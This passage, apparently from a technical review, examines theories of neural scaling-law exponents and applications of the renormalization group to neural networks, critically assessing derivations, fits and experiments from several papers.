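The theories so far contain a number, a or d, that researchers can rarely measure independently in a large text collection. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two quantities that they can measure. Their idea is that more training data mainly lets a model use words from further back in the text. Let P be the number of training tokens. The derivation has four steps:

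1. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve by looking at the previous n tokens. It falls toward a limit H_∞ as n grows, with Hₙ − H_∞ proportional to n^(−γ).
2. For every pair of tokens, take the frequency with which they appear n positions apart, and subtract the frequency expected if they were independent. These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. It falls as n^(−β).
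3. A sample of P tokens gives each frequency a random error of about 1/√P. A correlation is detectable only if n^(−β) exceeds P^(−1/2), so the usable context is about P^(1/(2β)) tokens long.
4. If the model makes nearly full use of this context and no use of earlier tokens, its loss exceeds H_∞ by an amount proportional to the usable context raised to the power −γ. The scaling exponent is therefore

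α = γ/(2β).

For example, if β is 0.88, doubling the usable context takes 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much data. If γ is 0.325, that doubling lowers the reducible loss by about 20 percent.

This is a derived result. Steps 1 and 2 are regularities observed in text, step 3 compares a signal with noise, and step 4 depends on how well the model learns.

### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

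Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't measure γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length, so they estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models at each length.

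| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed α, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed α, all fitted points (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The observed ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. On TinyStories, the slope becomes shallower as the fit includes larger datasets. The theory predicts this kind of deviation once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

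The theory also predicts that the curves of loss against data for all context lengths n should coincide once the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). On TinyStories, the curve for 16 tokens should match the curve for 4 tokens with the data multiplied by 11.5 and the loss by 0.64. The curves for the GPT-2-style models did coincide on both datasets, and values of β outside its measured range gave a visibly worse match. This is stronger evidence than one matching slope because the same two exponents have to align all the curves.

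On TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues obtained consistent values of γ from LLaMA-style models and from GPT-2-style models with two ways of encoding word position. Other architectures, including the attention-free Mamba, approached the same entropy curve. The loss of the LLaMA-style models also fell with a slope compatible with the prediction, but their curves collapsed best with β near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With β at 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, so for these models the collapse and the slope support different values of β.

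### How far the result reaches

The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. In WikiText, the correlations change their rate of decay at a distance of about 32 tokens, and the experiments used only the correlations at shorter distances. Under the paper's formula, the scaling exponent could change once a larger dataset extends the usable context past that distance. The estimate of γ for WikiText is also fragile because it comes from the first three points of the entropy curve.

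Both slopes come from fits to the total loss, without subtracting H_∞. The omission matters little within the measured range, because the loss still follows the entropy at the edge of the usable context. But text is never fully predictable, so the total loss can't keep falling along the same power law.

The theory covers only the data-limited regime, in which the model is large enough and trains long enough that the amount of data is all that limits its performance. Developers usually increase model size and data together, and γ/(2β) doesn't predict how loss falls when they do. Simon and colleagues describe the theory as recent progress, but say that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

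Step 4 also requires fast learning within the usable context. If the error from using nearby tokens imperfectly shrinks as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). For a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ at context lengths up to 12 tokens. It was always larger than 0.185, so the language statistics γ and β determine the overall exponent.

They expect shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences to fail this condition. The number of possible contexts grows so quickly with length that these models would learn too slowly within the usable context, and δ would set a shallower slope. The deep networks that meet the condition would form a universality class in the physicists' sense, sharing an exponent on any one dataset even though their coefficients could differ substantially.

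Cagnetta and colleagues think this class may include Mamba-like models and perhaps convolutional networks. But convolutional networks can outperform transformers on a toy language with a hierarchical grammar, because they apply the same filters at every position. So there could be another class of architectures with a larger exponent on real text.

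## Scaling exponents proposed to be the same across models and data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current large language models share the same scaling exponents whatever text they train on. Data and architecture would change only the coefficients. Their hypothesis, which they published in June 2026 as a position paper, is that the loss of a large, well-trained model follows

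L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

Here τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is width and ℓ is depth. Each exponent comes from a derivation in a simplified model and from measurements, but none has a general proof.

Halving the data-limited part of the loss takes 8 times as much data if the exponent is 1/3. It takes about 76 times as much if the exponent is 0.16, which is within the range that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text statistics.

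### Training time and confident predictions

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A probability close to 1 therefore requires a score well above the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace the one-third exponent to this function. They trained a single layer to imitate another layer whose output probabilities are sharply peaked. The weights soon point in the right directions, and from then on they mainly grow. Let β be the typical size of the scores. The derivation uses an expansion from statistical physics, but it amounts to four steps:

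1. The top score beats the runner-up by βΔ, where the gap Δ varies between inputs. The model is unsure only when Δ is below about 1/β. This is true of a share of inputs proportional to 1/β, so the loss is proportional to 1/β.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then proportional to 1/β².
3. Gradient descent raises β at a rate proportional to this slope, so β³ grows in proportion to time.
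4. The loss therefore falls as τ^(−1/3).

The scores must already be large but still far smaller than those of the layer being imitated. When the target probabilities are nearly flat, the loss falls roughly exponentially instead.

Step 1 also assumes that near-ties between the top two tokens are reasonably common in the data, so the exponent of 1/3 is universal only among data where this holds. If the density of gaps shrank to zero in proportion to Δ, the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. If every gap exceeded some minimum, the exponent would be 1.

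Language seems to be peaked enough for the one-third law to apply. Liu and colleagues estimate that normally distributed scores need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to match the entropy of next-token predictions, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime begins. Later checkpoints of the Pythia models followed the law closely. However, the models' scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rotation of the weights, which the derivation does not cover.

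### Width and superposition

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in a hidden vector with at most a few thousand entries. It can represent more features than the vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Overlap between feature directions causes errors because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the typical overlap at a width of 1,000 is about 0.03. Doubling the width halves the squared error.

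Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, whether the frequencies of the features declined exponentially, linearly or as a moderate power law. When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features, and the exponent depended on how common the remaining features were.

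Very uneven feature frequencies are an exception. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to i^(−a), the exponent under strong superposition was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it depends on the data once a exceeds 1.5. For tokens in text, a is close to 1.

Liu and colleagues measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of language models. In their fit, they attributed all of the loss related to model size to width, although the wider models were usually deeper too.

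### Depth and similar layers

If each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of the answer with an independent error, the errors partly cancel and the total error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. The loss is quadratic in the error near its minimum, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

A different use of depth would give a different exponent. If the layers take small steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². The independent errors of ℓ steps add up to about 1/ℓ^(3/2), and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

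*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) favors the first account. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers turned the hidden vector by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models these angles shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, and successive changes had little correlation, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. The exponent alone would not be enough to decide between the accounts. In the paper's small test networks, layers that followed a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 when the target outputs were sharply peaked, because training had not finished.

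Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, looked for the cause of inverse-depth scaling in attention. Their models had to find the two most relevant items in a context and average their labels. With softmax attention, the loss fell toward a plateau roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, for every data spectrum they tried. Models with linear attention, which omits the softmax, gained almost nothing beyond two layers. On an easier task, linear attention gave power laws whose exponents depended on the data, while softmax attention needed only one layer.

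The softmax model's design helps produce this result, because its output is exactly the average of one prediction per layer, which makes a 1/ℓ term likely from the start. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in more realistic versions of the model.

### Laws for model size and compute

The exponents for width and depth together imply one for model size. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. With N fixed, c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when

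m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

If a model sees each token once, at a constant batch size and learning rate, training time is proportional to the number of tokens D, so the time term becomes a data term that falls as D^(−1/3). Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. The best split of a fixed compute budget C between N and D makes the two terms equal. N and D then both grow as √C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

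The coefficients determine the best number of tokens per parameter for that compute. In Liu and Gore's fits, this number is about 36 for Chinchilla, a group of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and about 21 for Farseer, a more recent group.

### Fits to language models

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models with the exponents fixed, then let the exponents vary as a check:

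| Family | Data left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | First one or two checkpoints of each model, plus the two smallest models for width and depth | Time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | The 10 runs with the least data, out of 245 | Data 0.34 ± 0.01, width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | The 80 runs with the highest loss, out of 404 | Data 0.349 ± 0.009, model size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

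The time and data exponents are close to the prediction. The width exponent for Chinchilla is about two standard errors below 1, and the size exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below 1/3. For Pythia, the width and depth terms depend on three coefficients fitted to only six models.

Liu and Gore had a reason to leave out poorly trained models, since the formula applies only after long training. But for Chinchilla and Farseer, they chose how many runs to drop by fixing the exponents at their predicted values and minimizing the uncertainty of the coefficients. This tends to favor runs that agree with the prediction, and the fits that let the exponents vary used the same runs.

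### The conflict with exponents derived from text

Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and that of Cagnetta and colleagues, with its data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, may both be right, but at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies.

This order is hard to explain if both mechanisms act at once. Their contributions to the loss would add up, and the one that shrinks more slowly would eventually dominate. With 1,000 times more data, a D^(−1/3) term falls to 10 percent of its original size and a D^(−0.16) term to 33 percent. For the one-third law to hold later, the limit on how much context a model can use would have to stop affecting the loss, and Liu and Gore do not say why it would.

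One theory also concerns what a model can learn from a given amount of text, while the other concerns how many training steps it needs. An experiment could distinguish the theories by training two models for the same number of steps, one on fresh text and the other on repeated text. If steps are the main limit, the two models should end with similar losses, at least until repetition causes overfitting.

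### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, support one part of the universality hypothesis. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points. Each point had about 13 neighbors, and the next step went to any of them with equal probability. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. They then moved toward real language in stages:

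| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

These exponents vary with the data and the training setup. The token-pair text and the web pages have the same vocabulary, and the models had the same depth, so a 1/m law should give both the same exponent for parameters. But the measured exponent fell by about half. It also depended on how the team scaled the initial weights and learning rates, and was about 0.5 under muP and 0.35 under the standard rules. Liu and Gore could reply that two-layer models are too small for the hypothesis to apply.

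### Do architecture and optimizer change the slope?

Early experiments found that similar architectures had nearly the same scaling exponent. But Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, report clearly different exponents for two kinds of small image network. They trained 90 models on CIFAR-100 and found that the error rate fell with the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.156 for a plain convolutional network and 0.106 for MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones.

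This comparison is weak because the slopes flatten as the models grow and the two families cover different sizes. The plain networks have 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, and the MobileNets have 214,000 to 19.8 million. Between roughly 0.3 and 5 million parameters, where the families overlap, the average slopes calculated from the published accuracies are about 0.11 for the plain network and 0.13 for MobileNetV2, which reverses the order of the two slopes.

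The optimizer can make a larger difference, at least in a simple model. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, kept a network's hidden features random and trained only its output weights. For data with a spectrum they consider typical of language, the exponent in the number of features was 0.12 ± 0.07 with gradient descent and 0.31 ± 0.02 with natural gradient descent, which corrects for how unevenly the features vary. A simplified stand-in for Muon also reached 0.31.

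Part of this difference arises because gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps, before it had converged, while the natural-gradient method solved the problem directly. With enough steps, gradient descent would approach the same solution, so the experiment shows how the exponent depends on the optimizer when training is limited.

Evidence from language models suggests that Muon mainly changes the coefficient. Ramani and Jain cite one report that Muon matches AdamW with 52 percent of the compute, and another in which the advantage of Muon and a similar optimizer shrinks to a factor of about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A larger exponent would instead make the advantage grow with scale. If the compute exponent is 1/6, needing 52 percent of the compute is equivalent to lowering the coefficient by about 10 percent.

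### How a fit can imitate a universal exponent

A power law with an unknown floor is easy to misread over a narrow range. Suppose the true loss is

1.5 + D^(−0.16),

where D is the amount of data relative to the smallest dataset. As D goes from 1 to 10, the curve

1.932 + 0.575 D^(−1/3)

stays within 0.4 percent of the true loss. An experimenter with slightly noisy measurements could easily report an exponent of 1/3. At D = 1,000 the true loss is 1.83, already below the floor of the imitation, which predicts 1.99.

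Fits can also underestimate the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved the fitted exponent for model size in Pythia. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same omission may explain why Kaplan and colleagues measured a small exponent for data.

Estimates of the data exponent from the Chinchilla experiments differ between methods by much more than the stated uncertainties. The original fit gave 0.28. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues obtained 0.30 ± 0.01 from about 200 runs, and Liu and Gore obtained 0.34 ± 0.01 from 235. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, most exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

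A single exponent may also be the wrong description, because an exponent measured in one range may not hold in the next. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) use a formula whose slope can change smoothly between ranges. They report that it predicts larger training runs considerably better than the usual sums of power laws.

### When whole loss curves coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that entire loss curves from models of different sizes coincide after rescaling. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess games. To rescale each curve, they subtracted the estimated irreducible loss, divided by the final reducible loss, and measured progress as a fraction of the full run. When the learning rate decayed to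 zero, the differences between sizes late in training were smaller than the random variation between repeated runs of one model.

The collapse occurs only if training length grows with model size at the compute-optimal rate and the learning rate scales properly with width. In one experiment, replacing muP with a constant learning rate separated the curves even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve.

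For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the usual scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the number of tokens and p the number of parameters, in suitable units. The best use of compute requires μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the two terms keep a fixed ratio at the end of training. After a fraction x of the run, the rescaled loss is

(rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = ν/μ.

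The curve does not depend on model size for any positive μ and ν, so the collapse is not evidence for an exponent of 1/3. Its shape does depend on the exponents. One-eighth of the way through a run, the reducible loss should be 1.5 times its final value if both exponents are 1/3, but only 1.2 times if both are 0.16.

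## The renormalization group applied to neural networks

The renormalization group (RG) is a method that repeatedly averages out a system's fine detail and tracks which parameters still matter. Physicists use it to explain why carbon dioxide, water and some magnets share critical exponents. Since 2014, researchers have applied it to neural networks in several ways. Some applications have made testable numerical predictions, but the best-known one mostly describes a familiar kind of network in physics terms.

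### Removing every second spin

Consider a long row of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(Jv₁v₂ + Jv₂v₃ + Jv₃v₄ + …),

where a positive coupling J favors neighbors that agree. To remove v₂, add the contributions from its two possible values. The result is e^(2J) + e^(−2J) if v₁ and v₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling J′ between v₁ and v₃ would make agreement e^(2J′) times as likely as disagreement, so

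e^(2J′) = (e^(2J) + e^(−2J))/2, or equivalently tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

Removing every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If the coupling J starts at 1, repeating this step reduces it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01.

A fixed point is a set of parameter values that a step leaves unchanged. This chain has one at J = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite J, where they all agree. Near infinite J, u = e^(−2J) measures how often neighbors disagree, and each step doubles it. A chain with u = 0.001 looks almost perfectly ordered over short distances, but after ten steps, when each remaining spin stands for 1,024 original ones, it is disordered. A parameter is relevant if it grows away from a fixed point with each step and irrelevant if it shrinks toward it. Near J = 0 the coupling is irrelevant, since a J of 0.1 becomes about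 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two.

In general, if a step shrinks all lengths by a factor b, it multiplies a small distance g from the fixed point by b^y. The parameter is relevant if y is positive and irrelevant if y is negative. The correlation length ξ, the distance over which spins influence one another, is roughly the distance at which g has grown to 1. After n steps that distance is bⁿ, and setting b^(ny)g = 1 gives

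ξ ∝ g^(−1/y).

The critical exponent of the correlation length is therefore ν = 1/y. For u in the spin chain, y = 1.

Two magnets may differ in hundreds of parameters. If only temperature and the external magnetic field are relevant, all the other differences shrink at each step, and both magnets approach the same fixed point with the same values of y. Details such as the crystal structure change the critical temperature but not the exponents.

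The central limit theorem works in the same way. Each step adds two independent copies of a variable and divides the sum by √2. The variance stays the same, while the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, shrinks by a factor of √2. After ten steps, a skewness of 2 has fallen to 0.06. The normal distribution is the fixed point. The mean is relevant because it grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so it has to be subtracted.

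An application of the method needs three things:

- A notion of scale, which separates fine detail from coarse structure.
- A coarse-graining step, which removes the finest detail and leaves a system of the same kind with new parameters.
- A flow of those parameters with a fixed point, near which the growth rates give exponents.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) point out in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that deep learning has no agreed notion of scale for either data or models. In a magnet, scale is obvious because the atoms have positions.

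### Stacked Boltzmann machines

The best-known application is *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014), which concerns restricted Boltzmann machines. These early networks have a layer of visible units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units. Each unit is +1 or −1, and the probability that the visible units take values v and the hidden units take values h is proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where the weights determine E. Training adjusts the weights until the visible units follow the distribution of the data. The hidden values can then serve as data for another machine stacked on top.

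The physicist Leo Kadanoff had proposed a version of the RG that also uses hidden spins. It couples them to the original spins through a function T(v, h) and then sums over the original spins:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)),

where H is the energy of the original system and H′ that of the coarse one. Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The two H terms cancel, and the right side becomes Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)), which is proportional to the machine's own distribution over its hidden units.

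This identity is exact, but it holds for any weights, including random ones. It therefore can't show that training makes a network coarse-grain its data.

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated snapshots of a two-dimensional magnet just above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer. This resembles block-spin averaging, which replaces the four spins in each 2 × 2 block with their average. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes this averaging as a teaching version of the RG. The architecture did not require nearby spins to share a hidden unit. But training included a penalty that pushed weights toward zero, and nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so many efficient ways of compressing the data would probably produce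 patches too.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected to the mapping. They gave an example of a transformation that preserves the free energy (minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all arrangements) but not the distribution of the original spins. Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”* that an exact transformation must meet a stronger condition,

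Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v,

which the example violates. They added that an error in their 2014 paper, which treated the two conditions as equivalent, may have caused the misunderstanding.

The reply answers the counterexample, but the stronger condition still doesn't guarantee useful coarse-graining, because hidden spins set by coin flips, independently of the original spins, also satisfy it. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick had argued more broadly that the RG has little to do with unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data). Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) explain in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* that this connection is difficult to make because the RG keeps the large-scale features that interest physicists, whereas unlabeled data do not determine which features matter.

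Iso and colleagues also measured a flow in machines trained on 25,000 snapshots of a 10 × 10 magnet at temperatures from 0 to 6. They repeatedly passed snapshots to the hidden layer and back, and a separate network estimated the temperature after each pass. The estimate moved toward the critical value of 2.27, whereas under the RG the temperature moves away from that value, because temperature is a relevant parameter. The comparison is imperfect, since each pass returns a grid of the original size instead of a coarser one. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) compared the weights of each layer directly with the RG and found similar blocks but quantitative disagreements, even for this simple magnet.

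### Signals passing through many layers

Another line of work treats depth as the scale and follows two inputs through an untrained network. Let ρ be 1 minus the correlation between their hidden vectors, so that ρ = 0 means that the network no longer distinguishes them. In a very wide, fully connected network with biases and a smooth activation function φ, a small ρ changes from one layer to the next as

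ρ_next ≈ χρ − κρ², with χ = C_W E[φ′(z)²].

C_W again sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and z is the total that a unit receives. The constant κ depends on the activation function and the initial weights. There are three cases:

- **Ordered phase, χ below 1.** The difference between the inputs dies out and gradients vanish. At χ = 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the difference remains after 100 layers.
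- **Chaotic phase, χ above 1.** Small differences grow until ρ reaches about (χ − 1)/κ, and gradients explode.
- **Critical initialization, χ = 1.** After ℓ layers, ρ is about 1/(κℓ), so the difference fades slowly.

This formula gives two exponents, both equal to 1. Just above the critical point, the final value of ρ is proportional to χ − 1. Below it, differences fade over about 1/(1 − χ) layers, so the depth that signals can reach diverges as χ approaches 1.

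*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) identified this as a known universality class. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, like an epidemic that has died out. If two inputs have identical hidden vectors at one layer, those vectors stay identical in every later layer, so the ordered phase is absorbing. Exponents of 1 and 1 belong to the mean-field class, in which every part of a system affects every other part equally. After rescaling with the calculated constants, the curves for several activation functions coincided except in the first few layers. The location of the critical point is not universal. For tanh with a bias scale of 0.3, the critical weight scale √C_W is about 1.396.

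Activation functions also fall into classes, which Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin define by how the size of a signal changes with depth in a critical network without biases. Let K be the mean square of a unit's total input. For tanh, each layer changes K to about K − 2K², so K falls as 1/(2ℓ) with depth ℓ. For sine, each layer changes K to about K − K², so K falls as 1/ℓ. The two functions belong to the same class because they share an exponent, although their coefficients differ. ReLU belongs to another class because K stays constant. The kink in ReLU also makes ρ fall as 1/ℓ² instead of 1/ℓ.

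Architecture can also change the universality class. In simulations by Tamai and colleagues, convolutional networks followed the laws of directed percolation, a class that includes models of a liquid seeping downward through porous rock. A convolutional unit receives input only from nearby positions, so a difference between two inputs has to spread from neighbor to neighbor. At the critical point of directed percolation along a line, the quantity corresponding to ρ falls as about ℓ^(−0.16), much more slowly than 1/ℓ.

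These exponents are definite predictions, derived for wide, fully connected networks and measured for convolutional ones, but they do not come from an RG calculation. Although the flow from layer to layer has a fixed point, no layer averages out the fine detail of the layer below, so depth acts more like time than like length. The convolutional result also covers only how signals move forward through untrained networks. Tamai and colleagues found that critical initialization is necessary but not sufficient for deep networks to perform as well as possible on new data.

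### A flow for networks trained on power-law data

Peraza Coppola and colleagues carry out an actual RG calculation for trained networks. They start with a very wide network whose outputs form a Gaussian process, and split its function into independent components, or modes, ordered by kernel eigenvalue. The eigenvalues fall as k^(−(1+a)), where k is the mode's number, and the target's squared components fall as k^(−(1+β)). With P training examples and training noise of strength r, the network learns a fraction

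λ_k/(λ_k + r/P)

of mode k, where λ_k is the eigenvalue. It therefore learns most of the modes below about (P/r)^(1/(1+a)) and little of the others. For a = 0.2 and P/r = 1,000, the threshold is at mode 316.

The mode number serves as the scale. A coarse-graining step averages out the highest modes, which the network can't learn, and renumbers the rest to fill the original range. The fixed point is a non-interacting Gaussian process, in which each mode fluctuates independently.

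Finite width or a different loss function makes the modes interact. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent this by adding a term proportional to the square of the total squared error,

U[Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²,

where f_k and y_k are the components of the output and the target. In most physical theories, an interaction is local, meaning that it links values at the same point in space. A single number, its scaling dimension, then determines how fast it grows under coarse-graining. The interaction here links every mode to every other, so it has no such number. If coarse-graining reduces the number of modes by a factor ℓ, some of its effects grow as ℓ^(2β) and others only as ℓ^(2β−1).

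Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore assign the interaction a scaling interval, from 2β − 1 to 2β. An interaction is relevant if the whole interval lies above zero and irrelevant if the whole interval lies below zero. In the case they treat in most detail, β equals 1 + a. With a = 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the number of modes multiplies the interaction's effects by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3.

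Although the interaction is relevant, it matters less as the dataset grows. Coarse-graining stops at the threshold between learnable and unlearnable modes. More data raises this threshold, leaving fewer steps in which the interaction can grow. Networks with different values of U therefore approach the same Gaussian-process learning curve.

The main terms of that curve fall as P^(−β/(1+a)) and P^(−a/(1+a)). The second exponent was already known from kernel regression with noisy labels, so the calculation mainly adds the corrections. For a = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the main exponents are 0.25 and 0.17, and those of the corrections range from 0.33 to 0.5. The relative size of the slowest correction falls only as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Two networks with the same limit could therefore differ noticeably at any realistic dataset size.

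In simulations with 1,000 training examples, the RG predicted the average error in each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it. It also predicted how to adjust the noise and the interaction so that a model with 500 examples matched the larger model's error in each mode they shared. These tests support the calculation within its own model, but they do not show that large networks trained on real data follow the same flow. The theory assumes strong regularization, and at this level of approximation it cannot distinguish training loss from test loss.

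### Exponents for grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples long before its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the renormalization group to this transition. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 97, using half of all possible pairs. In 30 runs, test accuracy rose fastest after about 145 passes through the training data.

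Hidden units have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to construct a notion of distance:

1. For every pair of units, calculate how strongly the loss depends on changing the sizes of both units' weights together. This coupling is large when the units respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights.
2. Place the units in a line so that strongly coupled ones are close together. The positions come from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the couplings.
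3. Merge neighboring units into 250 pairs and add up the couplings between pairs.
4. Record the average coupling between nearest neighbors and between second neighbors, before and after merging.

The line captures some structure. The nearest 2.5 percent of pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the farthest 2.5 percent, whereas couplings in a random order did not weaken with distance.

Chen and colleagues repeated this at 13 epochs and 5 values of weight decay, and fitted a linear map from the two average couplings before merging to the two after. Its eigenvalues were 1.57 and −1.62. Both are larger than 1 in size, so they counted both directions as relevant and matched them to weight decay and training time. The eigenvalues give y values of 0.65 and 0.69, from which standard formulas give five exponents:

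| Exponent | What it describes | From the fitted map | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Growth of the variation in loss between runs before the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| β | Change in total squared weights after it | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | Decline of the variation in squared weights after it | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| ν | Narrowing of the transition as the modulus grows | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | Response of the weights to weight decay at the transition | 1.870 | 2.001 |

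The values differ by 1 to 10 percent. This is less impressive than five separate successes, because all five predictions come from two fitted numbers. The fit also relies mainly on a few of the 65 measurements, since it gives full weight to the central one, 0.21 to each neighbor in epoch, and 0.05 to each neighbor in weight decay.

Whether both directions count as relevant depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues describe each merged pair by the average of its two units' squared weights. If they had used the total instead, every coupling between pairs would be a quarter as large. The eigenvalues would then be about 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. Physicists choose the convention that leaves the fixed point unchanged. Chen and colleagues fitted how differences between couplings change, but did not show that merging leaves the couplings at epoch 145 unchanged.

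The direct measurements also involve some choice. The fits for α, β and γ use different ranges of epochs, each covering only about a factor of three in distance from epoch 145. The fit for β starts at epoch 180, well after the steepest rise in accuracy. The variation in squared weights peaks at epoch 118, although in a large physical system it would peak at the transition.

The test of ν is more convincing because it uses a separate set of runs. In a finite physical system, a phase transition is spread over a range whose width shrinks with size L as L^(−1/ν). Chen and colleagues used the modulus p as the size and trained networks with seven moduli. They measured how much the epoch at which test accuracy reached 50 percent varied between runs, relative to its average. Doubling p reduced this variation to about 61 percent of its previous value, close to the 62 percent predicted by the fitted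 map. If the variation came only from the random choice of training pairs, it would probably fall to about 50 percent, since the number of pairs grows as p². Rescaling with the predicted exponent also made the accuracy curves for the seven moduli nearly coincide. But the hidden layer always had 500 units, so the test assumes that the modulus can replace the length of the chain of units as the measure of size.

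Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training runs are not samples from a system in thermal equilibrium. They also cite earlier work that describes grokking in some two-layer networks as a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. Such transitions do not normally have critical exponents of this kind. All their experiments used one task, one architecture and one optimizer. To show universality, they would need to find the same exponents in a different system.

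### Which applications make testable predictions

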